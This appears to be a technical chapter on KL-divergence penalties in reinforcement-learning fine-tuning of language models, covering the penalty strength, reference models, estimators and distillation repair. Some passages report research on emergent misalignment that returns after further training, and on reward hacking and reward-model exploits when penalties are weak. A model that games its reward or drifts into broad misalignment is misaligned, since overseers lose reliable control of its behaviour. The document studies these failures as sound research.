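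In a reinforcement learning test on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell more gradually as the KL penalty increased. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 66.3% of questions correctly before training and 90.7% after GRPO with no penalty. Accuracy was 87.7% at β = 0.1, 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1. At β = 1, the average reward was also lower than before training. The optimal policy π* never earns less reward than the reference, so that run must not have reached it.

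Adding data from outside the training task avoided much of this drawback. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, choosing examples whose responses were much more probable under an aligned model than under misaligned models. Such data penalize changes to the model's general behavior but not changes limited to the training task. This reduced general misalignment in the 7B model by 94% on average and left in-domain learning almost unchanged. The model could still learn the altered arithmetic.

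In the 7B model, the KL penalty kept incoherent answers to general questions at about 2% or less, compared with 11% to 15% for the selected data. In the 32B model, it suppressed general misalignment more than the 5% mix did on three of the four datasets.

Neither result guarantees that the protection will last. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty but found that the misalignment returned after minimal further training without one. Soligo and colleagues say it returned because general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and requires a smaller change to the parameters. In the earlier example, the general solution also changes the parameters less, by a total distance of 1.6 compared with 5 for the narrow one.

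Measurements of the effect are also sensitive to superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but it traces most of this rapid recovery to differences in response length between the datasets. With lengths equalized, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A defense tested on one dataset may therefore owe part of its success to such features.

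### Restoring behavior from an earlier version

Developers can also let training damage old behavior and repair it afterward. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes doing this with the distillation method from the previous section, using an earlier version of the student as the teacher. If the code already has a KL penalty, implementing this can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

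The company's engineers wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents and still followed instructions well, so they trained Qwen3-8B on the documents. To limit forgetting, they also tried mixing in chat responses from the original Qwen3-8B. These preserved chat skills better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it trains on text close to its own. Yiran lists the results in notes on the post.

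| Model | Knowledge of company documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost on instruction following. Knowledge of the documents rose by five points. The teacher had never seen the documents, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. The student may have become better at answering questions with what it had already learned.

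Distillation is optimal when the model matches the teacher, so full distillation on questions about the documents would erase the new knowledge. Developers avoid this by choosing prompts for the behavior they want to restore, such as general chat requests. The coverage gap that weakens the ordinary penalty helps here, because the KL term doesn't directly affect knowledge that the prompts don't call for.

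Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares this repair with the last stage of GLM-5's training, which recovers skills lost between stages of reinforcement learning. Developers could keep a deployed model up to date by alternating between training on new documents and distilling from an earlier checkpoint. Each repair still needs prompts that bring out the lost behavior, so developers have to know what the model has forgotten or sample broadly enough to find it.

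## Choosing the strength, the reference and the estimator

A developer who wants a KL penalty must choose its strength, the reference model to measure distance from, and a way to estimate the divergence from sampled text. The choice of estimator matters because some estimators apply a different penalty from the one in the formula, and some even push the policy away from the reference.

### Reading a value of β

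The reward and β affect the best policy only through the ratio r/β, so developers have to judge β against both the gap in reward between good and bad responses to the same prompt and the likely error in those rewards, ε. They can estimate ε by fitting the reward model twice on different halves of the data, scoring the same responses with both versions, and measuring how much the gaps between responses change.

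Ackermann and colleagues, for example, used β = 0.05 in their judge-graded mathematics runs. They rescaled the judge's five-point grades to a reward between 0 and 2, so a one-point grading error changes the reward by 0.5. Correct formatting could add as much as 3 more.

The table compares β = 0.05 with two larger values for a question the model initially solves 3% of the time (the smaller model's initial accuracy), ignoring the formatting terms. The lost reward is at most β · log(1/0.03). The last column gives the stability bound, tanh(ε/2β), for judge errors of up to one point.

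| β | Accuracy at the optimum | Reward lost | Ceiling on the loss | Most probability the errors can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 0.18 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.74 | 1.75 | 46% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 1.87 | 8.77 | 10% |

No β in the table gives both high accuracy and protection from a judge that is often wrong by a point. At 0.05, one extra point from the judge multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. A more accurate judge would help more than any change to β.

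The table gives optima, but the actual runs ended far from them. With a rule-based check and the same β, the smaller model reached 44.2% accuracy. By the odds formula, that accuracy would be optimal at a β of about 0.6, twelve times the value the developers set. Without a penalty, the model reached 52.1%, which would be optimal at a β of 0.56. These β estimates are rough because they treat all questions as equally hard, but they suggest that the length of training limited the policy much more than β did.

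Ackermann's team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, so its effective β changes as the model learns. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that with rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, the algorithm maximizes 2 · arcsin √p rather than p, the chance of a correct answer. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. A nominal β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 on a problem the model solves half the time and like 0.004 on one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Near p = 1 the slope grows faster than the pull of the penalty, so a small β doesn't keep accuracy below 100%.

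### A fixed price or a fixed budget

The simplest method is to pick one β and keep it. Lambert gives the example of an open training library whose default is 0.05.

Ziegler and colleagues instead picked a target divergence in 2019 and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = clip[(KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2]

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The controller raises β to pull the policy back when the measured KL is too high, and lowers β when the KL is too low. The clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. PPO's earlier variant instead doubled or halved β whenever the divergence strayed from its target. Lambert notes that with a controller, runs with different random seeds end at the same KL, which makes them easier to compare.

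A hard limit works like a controller that always hits its target. Among policies with KL ≤ K, the one with the most reward is the best penalized policy at whichever β makes its divergence equal to K. Rescaling the reward therefore doesn't change the policy. In the running example, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives B 65% of the time and has a divergence of 0.475 nats. Doubling all the rewards raises B's share to 93% if β is fixed, but leaves it at 65% under a limit of 0.475 nats.

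The drawback of fixing a KL limit instead of β is that a small change in the rewards can then change the policy a lot. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, swapping the scores at β = 0.1 moved only 5% of the probability. Under a limit of 0.368 nats, the same swap moves the first response's share from 0.9 to 0.1, because the effective β shrinks until even a gap of 0.01 is enough to reach the limit. On a real training set, all prompts share one β, so a shift this large happens only if the reward gaps are small on most prompts.

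A KL target can also be too high. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, perfect accuracy requires only 2.3 nats. With a target of 6 nats, the controller keeps lowering β, and the other 3.7 nats come from changes that don't increase the reward, such as narrowing the range of correct answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports that when the penalty is too weak, task reward and the KL from the reference keep rising while accuracy on held-out problems falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The collection recommends a β of at least 0.001, which can slow the drift but, for a reward of 0 or 1, hardly changes the policy that training moves toward. Its advice to test on held-out problems is more useful, since neither the reward nor the KL shows when accuracy starts to fall.

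### Adjusting β for each batch or pair

In direct preference optimization, β also sets the size of the updates. Let M be the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The gradient is proportional to β · σ(−βM), where σ is the logistic function. M is zero at the start of training, so doubling β doubles the first updates, even though it brings the optimum closer to the reference.

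Several methods therefore vary β during training. β-DPO sets it from the margins in each batch, and ε-DPO adjusts it by testing small perturbations. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) combines a fast adjustment with a slow one. The fast one multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the batch, so that ambiguous pairs produce larger updates. The slow one raises the baseline β when a running average of the KL exceeds a target.

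The fast adjustment depends on a higher β strengthening the updates, while the slow one depends on it restraining them. By the gradient formula, raising β weakens an update only once βM exceeds about 1.28. At β = 0.1, that happens only after training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by about 360,000.

Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 pairs for 120 steps. Two judge models preferred the adaptive version's answers to those of the best fixed β in 86% of comparisons. But that fixed β was 0.2, the largest of the three Chai tried, while the adaptive method starts at 0.1 and exceeds 0.2 whenever H is above 0.25. In such a short run, larger updates alone might explain the adaptive version's advantage. The judges also differed on how often it beat β-DPO, with rates of 91% from GPT-4o-mini and 64% from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On safety prompts, the adaptive version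 beat the original model only 30.5% of the time, so adapting β didn't preserve the original model's performance on those prompts.

### Trying other strengths without retraining

A sweep of β normally requires one training run per value. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, approximate the sweep with a single trained model. If π_β is the best policy at β, then π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising this ratio to a power m gives exp(m · r/β), so

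π_ref(y)^(1−m) · π_β(y)^m

is, after rescaling, the best policy at β/m. Setting m = 0 gives the reference, m = 1 the trained model, and m = 2 the policy that half the penalty would have produced.

No program can rescale over all possible texts, so the method works one token at a time. It runs both models, adds m times the trained model's raw scores for the next token to (1 − m) times the reference's, and samples from the result. Working token by token introduces the error. Suppose the reference picks each of two openings half the time. The first always leads to an answer with reward 0.7, while the second is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 or 0. The best policy picks the second opening 69% of the time at β = 0.2 and 91% of the time at β = 0.1. Mixing the β = 0.2 model with the reference at m = 2 gives 84%.

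The token-by-token mixture gives too low a probability here because it doesn't account for how training changed the text after the opening. In general, it assigns too little probability to openings whose continuations changed a lot when m is above 1, and too much when m is below 1.

Generation takes roughly twice the computation because both models have to run. Developers can avoid this in a finished product by trying many values of m on test prompts and then training once at the β that did best. The label β/m is exact only if the first run reached its optimum. If that run stopped early, as the mathematics runs above did, m still strengthens or weakens whatever the model learned, but the result no longer corresponds to training at β/m.

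### A fixed reference

A fixed reference protects the starting model's abilities, which aren't always the ones developers want to protect. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines skills that a model gains and then loses during reinforcement learning. On coding tasks, where the starting model could already find most solutions, a stronger penalty preserved them. On mathematics, penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 held back learning and still left more lasting losses than replaying the model's own successful answers.

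In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a penalty until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint with a KL penalty that used it as the reference. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline, and at β = 1 it prevented both decline and improvement. Using the original base model as the reference instead led to rapid deterioration.

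They attribute the decline to the direction of the divergence. Raising β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) sharply, but KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives, fell much more slowly. They therefore added one correct answer from the reference to every group of training responses and adjusted the objective to match. This prevented the decline, consistent with the earlier results on replay.

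### Resetting the reference

With reference resets, each converged round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so n rounds produce the optimal policy for a single round at β/n. Resets therefore weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the same reward error persists through all the rounds, the stability bound becomes tanh(nε/2β). In the earlier example of a reward model with a rare exploit, seven rounds at β = 1 reach nearly the highest true reward possible at any β. Twenty rounds correspond to β = 0.05, where the exploit dominates the policy's output.

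Ackermann and colleagues tested a declining schedule that keeps the first reference and uses β/i in round i. It has the same optimum as resets but helped less. The difference is surprising because, if earlier rounds have converged, the reset objective in round i is exactly i times the scheduled objective, apart from a constant. In theory, then, a reset only scales up the gradient by a factor of i.

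So the advantage probably depends on rounds that don't end exactly at their optimum. A reset anchors the next round to the policy that training reached, whereas the schedule anchors it to the first model. Ackermann and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that resets keep the policy close to a region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round. They also found that longer rounds generally work better, which increases the amount of training that resets require.

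*What Broke & Why* advises against frequent resets when the reference is meant to protect the base model's abilities, and recommends a higher β or earlier stopping instead. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance after removing resets and the KL penalty together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

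### A moving average

A gentler method lets the reference trail behind the policy. After each update, the reference's parameters become η times their old value plus 1 − η times the policy's. Zhang and Ba (2026) analyze this method in *EMA Policy Gradient* for small parameter changes. Let κ be the learning rate times β times the curvature of the KL in a given direction. The gap between policy and reference in that direction converges if κ is below 1 + η, and does so without oscillating if κ is at most η.

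Their equations also show how fast the policy moves under a steady push from the reward. Once the gap has settled, its speed as a share of the unpenalized speed is

(1 − η)/(1 − η + κ)

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy stops. With η = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, it moves at half speed for as long as the push lasts. With η = 0 (the reference is the previous policy), it moves at 99% of full speed. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but only a fixed one determines where it ends up.

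For reasoning tasks, it may be enough to limit how fast the policy changes. Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and using a moving average of the policy as the reference raised mean accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.3% with GRPO to 52.8%. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. They also found that full fine-tuning collapsed without some penalty, whereas others have reported successful training at β = 0.

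Work on image and video generators, however, suggests that updating the reference carries risks. According to *SIFR* (2026), earlier work on image models found that copying the policy into the reference after every round brought quick gains and then instability, while averaging it in more slowly was steadier. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a drifting reference makes reward hacking more likely, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, with some loss of speed.

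The clearest failure of a moving reference is in *Think over Trajectories* (2026), where Zhang, Han and colleagues trained a video model to draw a phone's route on a map from the cell towers it had connected to. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning made the videos increasingly similar and uninformative. A penalty toward the previous policy made this worse, while a penalty toward the fixed supervised model prevented it. The speed formula explains why the previous policy is a poor reference, but not why it would be worse than using no penalty. The evidence is one figure for one video model, so the safest conclusion is that a moving reference can't replace a fixed one when the reward omits something important, here the quality of the drawing.

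Developers can penalize distance from both the original model and the latest policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, by He, Qu and colleagues, points out that most RLHF already restrains the policy toward two models, the supervised one through the penalty and the current one through clipping, and proposes a single objective that balances the two. By the logit formula, with a penalty of β₀ toward the original model and β₁ toward the latest policy, repeated rounds converge to the optimal policy for β₀ alone, and β₁ affects only how fast they converge. Each round leaves a fraction β₁/(β₀ + β₁) of the remaining distance in log-odds, so at β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9 the policy covers a tenth of the remaining distance per round.

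### Three estimators of the same divergence

Training programs estimate the KL from sampled tokens. Let w = π_ref/π be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The usual estimators, which John Schulman described in 2020, are

k1 = −log w

k2 = (log w)²/2

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The estimators k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's samples. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative for a single token, which is one reason GRPO uses it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

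The gradient also depends on whether the program puts the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed penalty on each sample, and training makes samples with larger penalties less likely. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself. For example, if the reference gives A and B equal probability and the policy gives A 90%, the true KL is 0.368, and its slope with respect to the policy's log-odds of A is 0.198. Here, a positive slope means the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference.

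| Estimator | Average value | Slope when in the reward | Slope when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Two of the six combinations are correct: k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise but does not restrain the policy on average. With k2 or k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference in this example. Both estimators heavily penalize B, which the policy now gives too rarely, so training makes B even rarer.

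GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), as Zhang and Ba and several earlier papers note. The optimal policy under this penalty therefore follows the forward-KL formula given earlier, β · π_ref/(c − r), rather than the logit rule. In the running example, both formulas give B about 65% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the logit rule gives B 99.98% of the time, while the forward-KL formula gives it 92% of the time and the lower-scoring response the other 8%.

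Zhang and Ba correct k1 and k3 by multiplying them by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient. If an older policy wrote the samples, the estimate must also be weighted by the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

They also reduce the noise by computing the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens at each step and sampling only the rest. Combined with the moving average, this raised accuracy on the search task from 34.8% to 36.4% with the usual direction of KL and to 42.3% with the reversed one. Adding a term that spreads probability to less likely tokens raised accuracy with the usual direction to 42.5%. The choice of estimator mattered less in the *ARMOR* experiments, where k2 and k3 led to the same pattern of delayed decline.

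### Whether a token pays for later divergence

Even k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient only for each token's divergence taken separately. The KL of a whole response is the sum of its per-token divergences, and an early token changes the later terms by leading to text where the two models differ more or less. A penalty in the loss normally ignores this effect.

In the example with two openings, the best policy at β = 0.2 picks the second opening 69% of the time. After that opening, the policy has to move away from the reference to get the good answer, which adds a penalty of 0.13. If training doesn't count this later penalty against the opening, the policy picks it 81% of the time.

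Putting k1 in the reward would charge the opening correctly, but GRPO then normalizes the reward. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, so they differ only in their KL cost. Dividing by the spread turns those differences into advantages of the usual size, and β cancels out, so a tiny penalty has as much influence as a large one. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantage from the original reward and subtract the penalty afterward. The weight on token i becomes

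advantage − β · Σ_{j≥i} log [π(token j)/π_ref(token j)]

where the sum covers the token itself and everything after it. In their main experiment, on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this correction raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The policy also kept a higher entropy and drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite for reasoning and agent training, where responses are long and rewards reliable. They argue that penalizing each token for all later divergence doesn't help there. On the search task, an older method that penalizes whole responses and also uses a moving average scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

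Noise may account for part of the disagreement. If the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum over 10,000 later tokens has a standard deviation of 10. At β = 0.04, that adds noise of 0.4 to advantages typically around 1. Over a few hundred tokens, the noise is below 0.1. The correction of Yao and colleagues follows the gradient of the written objective, so the formulas for the best penalized policy apply to it most directly, apart from the effect of normalizing rewards. The per-token penalty is a different objective. It may train better on long responses, but it restrains early tokens less than the nominal β suggests.
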